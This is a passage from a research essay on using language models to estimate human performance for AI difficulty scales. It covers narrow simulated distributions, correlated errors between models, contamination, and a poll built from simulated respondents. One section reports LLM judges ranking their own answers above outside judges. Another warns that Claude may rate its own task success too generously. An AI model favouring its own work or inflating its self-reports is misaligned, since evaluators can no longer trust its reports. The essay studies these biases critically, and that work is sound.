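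Larger models scored higher on SimBench, and among eight models the scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that today's stronger models would score above 40.8. But extra reasoning time didn't help, and Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet overstated the importance of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did. Models that predict whole populations more accurately may therefore not be better at estimating the gaps between groups.

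### From opinions to success rates

The direction of a group difference should be easier to estimate for test results than for opinions. People with more schooling usually do better on a test item, but they may be more or less likely to agree with an opinion, depending on the opinion.

Models may still get the size of the gap wrong. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates can solve an item. A model that inflates the gap by a factor of 2.3, as Sonnet typically did on American opinions, will subtract 46 points from the graduates' rate and estimate 14% for non-graduates. A model that shrinks the gap to 0.29 of its real size, as Mixtral did on happiness, will estimate 54%. We can't tell from opinion surveys which error to expect on a test. If models overestimate the effect of education on test results as they do for life satisfaction, their estimates for adults who left school early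 will be too low.

It can also be difficult to predict which group will do better on a question when countries have different curricula. A model that relies only on American pupils' tendency to do better than Egyptian ones will wrongly predict that they do better on the bare fraction sum, even if it estimates the average gap accurately. The near-zero correlation for one cluster of TIMSS countries suggests that models have trouble predicting such differences.

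Researchers could measure these errors separately by comparing the real gap $g_i$ between two groups on each item with the model's estimate $\hat{g}_i$:

$$\hat{g}_i = a + b\,g_i + e_i$$

The gaps must keep their signs, so that a reversal counts as an error. The model understates how much the gap varies between items if $b$ is below 1, and overstates this variation if $b$ is above 1. A model that applies the same gap to every item has a $b$ of zero, even if its average gap is correct. Large leftover errors $e_i$ mean that the model predicts the differences on the wrong items.

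SimBench compares demographic groups only on opinion surveys, so it doesn't test whether models reproduce differences in performance between groups. It could have done so, since some of its datasets contain factual questions that people can get wrong.

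## Do models reproduce the variety of people within a group?

A model could correctly estimate every group's average, and therefore the gaps between groups, and still be badly wrong about how many people can do something difficult. That number also depends on how much people within each group vary. Romero and colleagues want their scales to show where AI systems "exceed typical humans yet remain below human tails", and an average contains very little information about the tails.

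Suppose that ability in a population follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that people solve an item if their ability is at least $t$. The share who succeed is

$$p = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of people who are less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The table compares a real population with $\sigma = 1$ and a simulated one with the same mean but $\sigma = 0.63$. The difficulty levels come from Romero and colleagues' formula with a base of 10.

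| Ability the item requires | Real success rate | Real level | Simulated success rate | Simulated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 unit above average | 16% | 1.30 | 5.6% | 1.75 |
| 2 units above average | 2.3% | 2.14 | 0.075% | 3.62 |
| 3.09 units above average | 0.1% | 3.50 | 0.00005% | 6.83 |

If a model treats people as too alike, an item that one real person in 1,000 can solve appears solvable by only one in two million, which places it more than three levels too high in difficulty. The fitted base $B$ could also be far too high, because the simulated success rate falls too steeply as items get harder. When the required ability rises from one unit above average to two, the real success rate falls by a factor of 7, but the simulated rate falls by a factor of 75.

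### Too little spread, and the wrong shape

The 0.63 is a realistic figure, at least for opinions and choices. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) divided the standard deviation of simulated answers to each question by that of people's answers. The typical ratio was 0.63 in a collection of 18 new studies, 0.58 in a survey of about 2,000 Americans and 0.49 in a set of social science experiments. It was 0.99 for GPT-3's answers about American politics, but that figure covers only four questions. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) describes too little spread as the recurring finding in research on silicon samples.

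Ahn and colleagues found that the simulated answers were not only narrower in spread than the real ones but also differently shaped. They measured how lopsided the answers to each question were, and the simulated values had a correlation of only 0.40 with the real ones. When they compressed the real answers by the same amount, the correlation was 0.75, so compression alone does not explain the mismatch. Stretching a simulated distribution would therefore not restore its tails.

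Most of the variety that models miss reflects lasting differences between people, not carelessness or changes of mood. When participants in the survey of 2,000 Americans answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation around each question's average persisted.

The 18 studies come from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers still varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On questions with right answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, even though their prompts included the participants' own results on cognitive tests. The simulated Norwegian pupils similarly bunched near full marks.

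The narrowing also varies by question. On World Values Survey questions in Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that the standard deviation of simulated answers was on average only about 24% of the real one, but around 70% on whether homosexuality is justifiable. A single correction factor would leave the spread of answers too narrow on some questions and make it too wide on others.

### Realistic answers from unrealistic people

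A model can reproduce the right spread of answers on every question without simulating realistic people. Suppose 1% of people can solve each of ten hard test items. If the same 1% solve all ten, one person in 100 can match an AI system that solves them all, but if success on one item is unrelated to success on the others, practically nobody can. The success rate on each item is the same in both cases, so these rates alone aren't enough to work out how rare the system's performance is among people.

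Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare whole respondents. They treat each person's answers to 100 survey questions as one point, and the distance between two people is their average difference across the questions. For every real person, they find the nearest simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on the people whom the simulation covers worst while ignoring a few outliers, and divide it by the same figure among real people. The result is the respondent coverage gap:

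$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{\mathcal{H}\to\mathcal{G}}}{d^{95}_{\mathcal{H}\to\mathcal{H}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of real people and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simulated people. A value of 1 means the simulation covers the real people as well as another sample of people would. Higher values mean some kinds of people have no close match in the simulation.

Kumagae and Kaneko had six models each play 100 people from each of hundreds of American demographic groups, such as women in their thirties, and compared the simulated people with 100 real members of each group. They also tested simple statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the group's real answers to that question. Another, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

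| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Draws that keep pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models after calibration | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore any connection between a person's answers. This comparison is unfair to the models, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same people they used for the evaluation, while the models were given only a demographic description and a few of their own earlier answers. The models also did much worse than a new sample of real people, a comparison that doesn't have this problem.

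Calibration gave the models similar help by changing their answers until the distribution for each question matched the real group's. The calibrated models did slightly better than independent draws but worse than the copula. The models therefore get the frequencies of individual answers wrong and also combine answers in ways that leave some real people without a close match.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced simulated people who clustered around typical profiles. On the election survey, the other three models also produced people unlike any real respondent. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of distortion in musical taste. Its simulated versions of 9,249 Americans liked too many genres, and the links between liking one genre and liking another were badly distorted.

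Better settings helped a little, but none matched the copula. Showing a model all its earlier answers, instead of up to three, lowered the gap in all 12 combinations of model and survey. On the election survey, the stronger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as independent draws. Simulating 10,000 people per group instead of 100 lowered the gap on the World Values Survey to between 1.09 and 1.13 for three open-weight models. Extrapolating roughly, Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that reaching 1 would take at least 500,000.

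### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model may have good information about how a group's answers vary and still fail to reproduce that variation when it generates answers one at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first showed this with artificial tasks. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. It could state the 70/30 split correctly, but that only required repeating the instruction.

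Their test on real opinions is more informative. They took 100 questions with five answer options from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. Separately, they asked it once per question for the whole population's distribution of answers, without describing anyone. They measured the error as the total variation distance between the real shares $p_x$ and the estimated shares $q_x$, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option:

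$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_x - q_x|$$

The error was 0.46 for role-play and 0.22 for the single description. Matching the simulated people to the actual respondents' demographics didn't help, as the error was then 0.48. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls per person and question, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question combinations.

A model asked repeatedly to simulate people with the same six demographic traits should sometimes give different answers, because thousands of people share those traits and disagree with one another. One person might consistently give the same answer 50 times, but a group that varied would not. This matters most for rare abilities. If 1% of people with every demographic profile can solve an item, a model that always gives each profile's most likely result will produce no successes.

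Even a model that sampled perfectly would need about 100,000 calls to measure a success rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, whereas a model asked for the rate directly can answer 0.1% in one call. This is a strong argument for Romero and colleagues' choice of direct estimates over role-play.

An error of 0.22 is still large, and it comes from opinion questions with five options, where few shares are near 0.1%, so it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate at the extremes. Describing still had a lower error than role-play on the 25 questions where the descriptions were worst, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. But Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a description in advance for a new population without real data.

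### Why the answers narrow

One likely cause of low variety is the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This training rewards good answers, so a model that always gives the best answer scores higher than one that gives it only 60% of the time. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking pretrained models and their assistant versions to sample from five stated distributions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

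They also tested OLMo 2 at each stage of its training, since its developers released every stage. Its error rose at each stage after pretraining, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. More training alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because a version of Qwen with extensive extra training on code, but no training to follow instructions, had an error of only 0.17. These were all small models, and even the pretrained versions didn't sample reliably.

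Human preferences may contribute to the narrowing of models' answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people comparing answers tend to prefer the one the pretrained model gives a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Training on these preferences favours conventional answers. This can't be the only cause, because Mistral's developers say they trained its assistant version on example answers, without reinforcement learning from human preferences. The 2026 study also found that output can be too varied rather than too narrow, depending on the model and the dataset.

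The other suspected cause is that the descriptions of people contain too little detail. In the earlier example, half the population are graduates, 70% of whom can solve an item, and half are non-graduates, 30% of whom can. The differences within these two groups account for 84% of the variance in results. A model that gives everyone with the same profile the same result loses all of that variance, even if it exaggerates the differences between groups, as Chen and colleagues found for political views.

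There is only weak evidence that giving a model more personal detail restores variety. In Peng, Gui and colleagues' studies, the correlation between simulated and real people's answers rose from 0.08 with no personal information to 0.15 with demographics and 0.20 with the full record of 500 answers. But the twins' answers were still closer to those of the model with no persona than to those of the people they represented. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) also found that more detailed personas didn't noticeably increase the variety of words in a model's writing.

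### Attempts to restore the variety

The easiest remedy is to vary the prompt. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, reworded the questions and moved the description of the person to different places. This cut the role-play error from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 for a direct description. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans also tracked the real one more closely, so the extra variation wasn't just noise.

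Fine-tuning can bring the spread of a model's answers closer to the human spread while making its average answers less accurate. Ahn and colleagues analysed studies by Peng, Gui and colleagues and found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the average error in the mean answer to a question grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. A more specialised method, in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026), reproduced the spread of answers better than several alternatives, although the paper compares distributions in detail for only two World Values Survey questions.

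Richer backstories address thin descriptions more directly. An earlier method had a pretrained model invent people by answering a single request, "Tell me about yourself". *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces this with a long interview and has a language model check the answers for consistency. The platform from Yu and colleagues uses life stories of this kind. Its simulated opinions came closer to real ones, but not as close as those of a human sample. For a test, matching the simulated people's age and education to the target population also doesn't ensure that the right number of them have a given skill, such as dividing by a fraction.

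*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specified each simulated pupil's abilities directly. It used 15 fraction-subtraction items that 536 real pupils had answered, and divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. Each prompt listed which skills the simulated pupil had and lacked, which gives 32 possible combinations. In one version, each pupil had an independent 50% chance of having each skill. In the other, each combination was as common as the real pupils' answers implied.

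Both versions brought the distribution of ability closer to the real one for all eight model configurations. Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning turned on had the best results. The rank correlation between its estimated item difficulties and the real ones rose from 0.24 to 0.86 with coin tosses and 0.90 with the realistic mix, and the root mean squared error in difficulty fell from 6.31 to 1.30 and 0.90 respectively. For a pupil of average ability, an error of 0.90 can still turn a true success rate of 50% into an estimate of 71%.

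This is the most promising result for simulating tests, but the researchers supplied the mix of abilities, as in Acquaye and colleagues' classrooms. The coin tosses would produce the same mix for every country, and the realistic version needed answers from the pupils the simulation was supposed to replace.

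## When the system being measured supplies the yardstick

Researchers usually simulate pupils to learn about pupils, but Romero and colleagues want human success rates so that they can score AI systems. In their proposal, a language model therefore helps set the standard for measuring other language models, or even itself.

### Where models enter the chain

Language models rate each test item's demands on the 18 ADeLe scales, then estimate what share of the world population would solve the item. Evaluators then place AI systems on the resulting scale, and they most want to place language models. Zhou and colleagues had already profiled 15 language models on the uncalibrated scales. Romero and colleagues also disclose that they used language models to polish the wording of rubrics and to help with code.

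The human data in this process are the success rates in the prompts and the human ratings that Zhou and colleagues used to check the model's ratings.

Critics can make three separate complaints about this arrangement. The first is that the evaluator may have built the scale in a way that guarantees the result, whatever people can really do. The second is that the estimating model and the model under test may be wrong about the same things because they learned from similar text. The third is that a model may seem good at estimating human performance because it saw the published results in training.

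### Measuring feet with a foot

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that their method may look circular but argue that it isn't. They say we can take the average foot length of the world population as a unit, divide or multiply it, and use it to measure people's feet and then other objects.

They are right about units, since a foot can be 1.1 average feet long without paradox. But the reply works only if somebody has measured enough feet to know the average. A closer analogy would be a person who has seen the feet of 15-year-old schoolchildren and guesses the average for humanity. A stick cut to that length could still be used to find out which of two tables is longer, but it might not be as long as the average human foot.

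The metre, which Romero and colleagues also mention, has the same history. Its founders meant it to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but they slightly underestimated that distance, which is about 10,002 km rather than 10,000 km. This doesn't make measurements of tables or roads wrong, because the metre is a convention. But anyone who used the original definition to work out the distance from the pole to the equator would be wrong by about 2 km.

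A scale for AI can be conventional in the same way. Evaluators may call a certain kind of question level 4 and use the label consistently. But Romero and colleagues want to say what proportion of humanity reaches level 4, which is a factual claim about people and can be false.

### How an error changes an AI system's standing

Suppose that 50% of people can really solve level 1 questions on some scale and 5% can solve level 3 questions. Success falls by a factor of 10 over two steps, so the base is

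$$B = \sqrt{\frac{0.50}{0.05}} = 3.16$$

Romero and colleagues describe level 5 as the level that roughly one person in $B^5$ reaches. By the same rule, one person in $3.16^4$, or one in 100, reaches level 4 here. If a model gets the level 1 figure right but estimates 15% for level 3, the base falls to 1.83, and level 4 becomes the level that one person in 11 reaches.

| Estimated success at level 3 | Base $B$ | Level 4 means |
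|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.83 | 1 person in 11 |
| 5% (the true rate) | 3.16 | 1 person in 100 |
| 1% | 7.07 | 1 person in 2,500 |

An AI system at level 4 gives the same answers in all three rows, and people are equally able in all three. Yet the system's standing ranges from the top 9% of humanity to the top 0.04%. (Extending the straight line through the two points, instead of using the rule of thumb, gives one in 63 for the true rates and one in 12 for the 15% estimate. The error is then fivefold instead of ninefold.)

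The base can also be right when the estimates are wrong. If the model halved both figures, to 25% and 2.5%, the base would still be 3.16, but the estimates would leave out half of the people who can solve these questions.

Nobody knows whether models overestimate or underestimate how well the world population would perform. Models tend to underestimate how hard exam questions are for students, and if they do the same for untested adults, AI systems will look less exceptional than they are. But four of Romero and colleagues' five models gave estimates for the world population that were very far from the measured TIMSS rates. If those estimates are far too low, AI systems will look more exceptional than they are. The errors may also differ from one scale to another, which would distort comparisons between an AI system's reasoning and its knowledge.

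### When the judge also arranges the results

Research on search engines has a clear case of dependence by definition. To compare search systems, researchers need relevance judgments, or grades for how well each document answers a query. People used to assign these grades, but language models now assign many of them. Language models are also good at re-ranking, which means sorting a system's results so that the best come first.

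*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) combined the two roles, using systems submitted to the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. It used a model-based judge called UMBRELA to re-rank every system's results, then scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's grades and human ones. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top. The systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades and higher with UMBRELA's. We should expect this, because the re-ranked lists were already in perfect order by UMBRELA's grades.

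The same judge can be used for a system that doesn't contain it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* regards model-based evaluators as valid in that case, so the problem is using a judge to evaluate a system that contains it. This is easy to do by accident because re-ranking and judging relevance are such similar tasks. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) deliberately uses re-ranking models as judges and tests how well they work by comparing their grades with those of TREC's human assessors.

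Agreement with people can also be weakest for the best systems, where it matters most. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that model judgments at TREC 2024 ranked systems in an order that correlated with the human ranking, but did not align strongly with human judgments for the best systems. If the same is true of AI evaluation, testing a model-made scale on ordinary systems won't show whether it works for the most advanced ones.

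The weakest objection to Romero and colleagues is that their measure depends by definition on the system being measured. Test designers wrote the answer key that determines whether the system gets a question right, so it can't pass by agreeing with the estimator. The human rates in the prompts also constrain the estimates, at least in principle.

### Errors that models share

An obvious precaution is to let one company's model estimate human performance and use the scale only for other companies' models. Evaluators could also average the estimates of several models. Both ideas depend on the models' errors being independent. If $m$ models have errors of typical size $\sigma$, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

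$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

If each model is typically off by 20 points, averaging three models with independent errors reduces the typical error to 11.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces it only to 18.4 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 17.6.

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from another study and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction. Still, the three models, each from a different company, provided little more information than one.

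Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote got some of these wrong because the other models agreed on a wrong answer.

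Using a model from another developer doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after controlling for other model features. An evaluator who uses the best available estimator to measure the best systems may therefore be choosing the pair with the most errors in common.

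These studies concern forecasts and exam answers. There is less evidence about estimates of human performance, though models' ratings of exam questions matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results. Romero and colleagues' models give widely different estimates of how the world population would perform, but they could still share an error. If one model estimates that 41% of people can solve an item and another estimates 5.5%, the true figure could be 60%, which would make both estimates too low.

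If the estimator and the AI system being measured share an error, the difficulty scale can hide the system's weaknesses. Suppose language models often fail questions in an unusual layout that most people handle easily. If the estimator predicts that people fail them too, it will rate those questions as very difficult, and an AI system that fails them will appear to fail only where nearly everyone does. The scale could also hide a strength if the estimator underrates how hard people find obscure facts that models recall easily. One reason to doubt that this effect is large is that models' difficulty ratings for exam questions barely reflected which questions they had got wrong themselves.

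### Judges that prefer their own answers

Researchers have found a more direct conflict of interest when models grade answers instead of estimating success rates. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. The models also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

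The judges showed this preference even when the models' names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. Removing the marking rubric didn't weaken it. The study concludes that a judge favours the kind of answer it would give, whether or not it can identify its own work.

Models that judge answers about images also tend to prefer their own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), all the judges did so to some degree, though GPT-4o's preference was relatively weak. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured one another in nine of twelve pairings.

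*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier measurements of this bias were flawed because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be judging correctly. The medical study avoids much of this problem by holding the answer fixed and comparing the judge with outsiders, although the outsiders are also models.

Romero and colleagues' estimator doesn't grade answers, so these results don't apply to it directly. But the same design would work for testing estimates of human success rates. An evaluator could take the items that one model family solves and other families fail, and check whether that family estimates lower human success rates on them than the other families do. Lower estimates would make the family's own successes look rarer among people.

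### Good predictions from memory

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test material. The usual concern is that this makes the model being tested look more able than it is. In demographic extrapolation, the training data of the model making the estimates may also have included people's results. The TIMSS booklet prints national success rates for each question, and Romero and colleagues took all their TIMSS questions from a public website of released items. ICAR is in the public domain, and its results include breakdowns by age and gender. Romero and colleagues report no test for contamination. They turned off web search, but that doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

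Zhou and colleagues included atypicality among their scales partly to deal with contamination. But a language model assigns the atypicality level by making an informed guess about what training data might contain, and nobody searches the data to check the guess.

A recalled figure can be correct, as 38% is for the international average on the flour question. But recalling it correctly is not evidence that a model can estimate results for the world population, which appear in no document. Suppose a model has memorized the results for 60% of the validation items, with an average error of one point, and has to estimate the other 40%, with an average error of 15 points. Its average error in validation is 6.6 points. For a population that nobody has tested, it has no results to recall, so its average error will be 15 points even if the new task is no harder.

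The poor TIMSS results are evidence that the models had not memorised the whole booklet, since a model that had would have missed the international averages by much less than 12 points. The ICAR results are harder to interpret because the models did best there, on just 25 public questions, and memory could account for part of that success.

Researchers could test whether a model's answer is estimated or memorized by changing the prompt in ways that would affect the two differently. For the flour question, the American rate is 52%, Singapore's is 79% and the international average is 38%.

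| Change | If the model estimates | If the model remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Use questions that the organisers never released | Error stays about the same | Error rises |
| Say that 40% of American pupils succeeded | Estimate falls below 38% | Estimate stays near 38% |
| Say that Singapore's 79% is Ghana's result | Estimate rises far above 38% | Estimate stays near 38% |
| Change the story and numbers but keep the difficulty | Estimate hardly changes | Estimate loses accuracy |

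Tests that alter rates or labels need careful interpretation, because an implausible figure, such as 79% for Ghana, may have little effect on the predictions of a model trained on accurate data. Small changes are therefore safer. Unreleased questions give the clearest test, and TIMSS already has them because it publishes only part of each assessment. Results published after a model's training cutoff would also work, as they did for forecasts of experiments.

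Researchers can also look for signs of leakage and repeat the analysis without the suspect items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* removed 154 suspect questions out of 568, and the average correlation between the models' errors barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Doing the same for ICAR would take very little work.

Contamination could also worsen over time. If estimates for the world population appear online beside the questions, later models may learn and repeat them, and their agreement with the earlier estimates will look like confirmation.

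### How long would a person take?

Evaluators have also begun to use models to estimate how long a task takes a person, which is usually measured by timing people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a system's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR has people attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. Its collection had about 230 tasks in March (METR, 2026).

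Timing people is slow and expensive, so Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses estimates from Claude, the company's own model, to measure how much time Claude saves. Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long a competent professional would need for each task without AI, which averaged about 1.4 hours. It also estimated how long each user had spent with AI, and the two estimates implied a saving of about 80%. To weight the tasks, Claude estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time between them. Anthropic combined these estimates with official employment and wage data and calculated that current AI models could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade.

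In one of two checks on the estimates, Anthropic reworded the prompt. This made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions on a logarithmic scale. As with Romero and colleagues' paraphrases, this shows that the model is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

The other check used 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its estimates from only each task's title and description, while the developers it was compared with knew the project.

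| Estimate | Rank correlation with real times | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for the ranking of tasks. On the logarithmic scale, though, Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in real times, compared with about 45% for the developers'.

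Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, and its estimates tended to be too high overall. Anthropic acknowledges having no real-world data to validate the estimates for the conversations themselves. The check covered software tasks, while the conversations also included legal work, teaching and planning restaurant menus.

In January, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude judge whether it had succeeded at each task, then plotted success against estimated human time, much as METR does. Success fell to 50% at 3.5 hours for requests through the company's programming interface and, by extrapolation, at about 19 hours for conversations in its app. METR's figure for Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours. Anthropic warns that users choose which tasks to bring to Claude and can correct it as it works, so the figures measure something different from METR's.

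Here Claude did the work and also supplied the values on both axes. If it rates its own work too generously on long tasks, the horizon will be too long. Its errors about human time could make the horizon too long or too short, because compression lowers its estimates for long tasks while its general tendency to overestimate raises them. Anthropic compared the success ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and checked only for what it calls directional accuracy. These ratings have a large effect on the conclusion, since allowing for failures reduced the estimated productivity gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

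The later editions build on these measures. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) applies the same framework to newer conversations. In June, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 people, linked to their usage data, that asks, among other things, what share of their work AI can do. This adds some human evidence, but the respondents are all Claude users, and their opinions of AI's abilities don't measure how long a task takes without it.

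### Other models as timekeepers

Using another company's model removes the most obvious conflict of interest. In February, METR (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code. On 34 pieces of work, GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates, with a logarithmic correlation of 0.83, and most were longer. The human figures were also estimates, not timings, so this comparison can't reveal a mistake that engineers and GPT-5 both make. METR treats the time savings calculated from GPT-5's estimates, between about 1.5-fold and 13-fold, as a soft upper bound.

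Epoch AI, a research organisation, used three judges from competing companies to estimate the human time behind changes to OpenAI's Codex software. The judges agreed closely on which changes were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But these correlations don't show whether the judges agreed on the number of hours, and on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. One judge might put a change at 24 hours, more than anyone could do in a day, and another at under ten. Epoch AI takes the middle estimate and says it has no true times to check it against.

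*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) compared model estimates with human times on two more benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave software tasks too narrow a range of times and consistently overestimated how long cybersecurity challenges take people. Both models made these errors, which resemble the ones Anthropic found in Claude.

Their alternative method estimates each task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, rather than asking a model for a time. It uses a version of item response theory, then fits a line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation. On the cybersecurity challenges, the method's estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded human times for 92.3% of tasks.

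Estimating how long a task takes people from how often AI models solve it makes the human estimate depend on AI performance by definition. Suppose a task takes people ten hours because they have to read thousands of pages, but nearly every AI model solves it. The method will rate the task as easy and predict a short human time, so the tasks where AI has the greatest advantage will look easy for people. The method works for tasks that are hard for AI and people for similar reasons, and only human timings can show which tasks those are.

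Liu and colleagues also find that AI's time horizon doubles about every six months, and they present this as independent support for METR's estimate of about seven months. But they calibrate their scale using METR's tasks and human completion times, so the support is less independent than they suggest.

### When the dependence does no harm

Some uses of a model-made scale don't depend on the human figures. If two AI systems are at levels 3 and 4 for reasoning, changing the base from 3.16 to 1.83 changes what those levels mean for people, but the second system is still ahead. Zhou and colleagues' predictions of which tasks a system will solve don't depend on the human figures either. They are tested against the system's actual successes and failures, which would reveal a bad rating even if the same kind of model had produced it.

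Claims about human performance need some human data. If evaluators can correct the model's average error with answers from a random sample of the reference population, it doesn't matter whether the estimator belongs to the same family as the system under test. They can correct estimates of task times the same way if people complete a random selection of the tasks without AI. A claim about one level of difficulty needs enough human answers at that level.

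Evaluators should also choose the estimator, the prompts and the scale before they test a system, and keep them fixed when comparing systems. Otherwise a new estimator could change an AI system's standing when neither the system nor humanity has changed. Romero and colleagues object to scales based on a population of AI models because those scales shift as AI improves. A scale that evaluators re-estimate with each new model would have the same problem.

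When no suitable human sample exists, a modest claim may still be safe. In the invented example, the share of people who reach level 4 was one in 11, one in 100 or one in 2,500, depending on the estimate for level 3. All three figures support the claim that a system at level 4 outperforms nine people in ten, but only the last supports the claim that it matches the top one in a thousand. An evaluator can make the first claim if the range of estimates is wide enough to include the true value. Differences between models' estimates can't show that it is, because the models may all be wrong in the same direction. The evaluator has to base the width of the range on errors measured against real people, in populations as unfamiliar to the model as the one in question.

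## What happens when simulated answers are reported as data about people

Even if an evaluator carefully states the range around a model's estimate, later readers may see only a single figure about people. In a well-documented case from opinion polling, Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas, published a "poll" on maternal health in March 2026. Aaru, a New York start-up, had simulated all the respondents.

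### From a simulation to "88% of Americans"

Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem. It also reports that nearly 60% of respondents said they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, but the respondents were simulated and had no such experiences. Heartland Forward explains only in a closing note that Aaru simulated thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. In the same note, it claims that this approach, unlike traditional polling, isn't subject to bias.

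In its press release of 19 March, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), Heartland Forward attributed those experiences to nearly 60% of "Americans" and declared a national mandate. It mentioned simulation at the end, but called it a polling method "surveying general-population adults", with oversamples in nine Southern states. These oversamples were more output from the same model, although the term normally means that more of a state's residents were surveyed.

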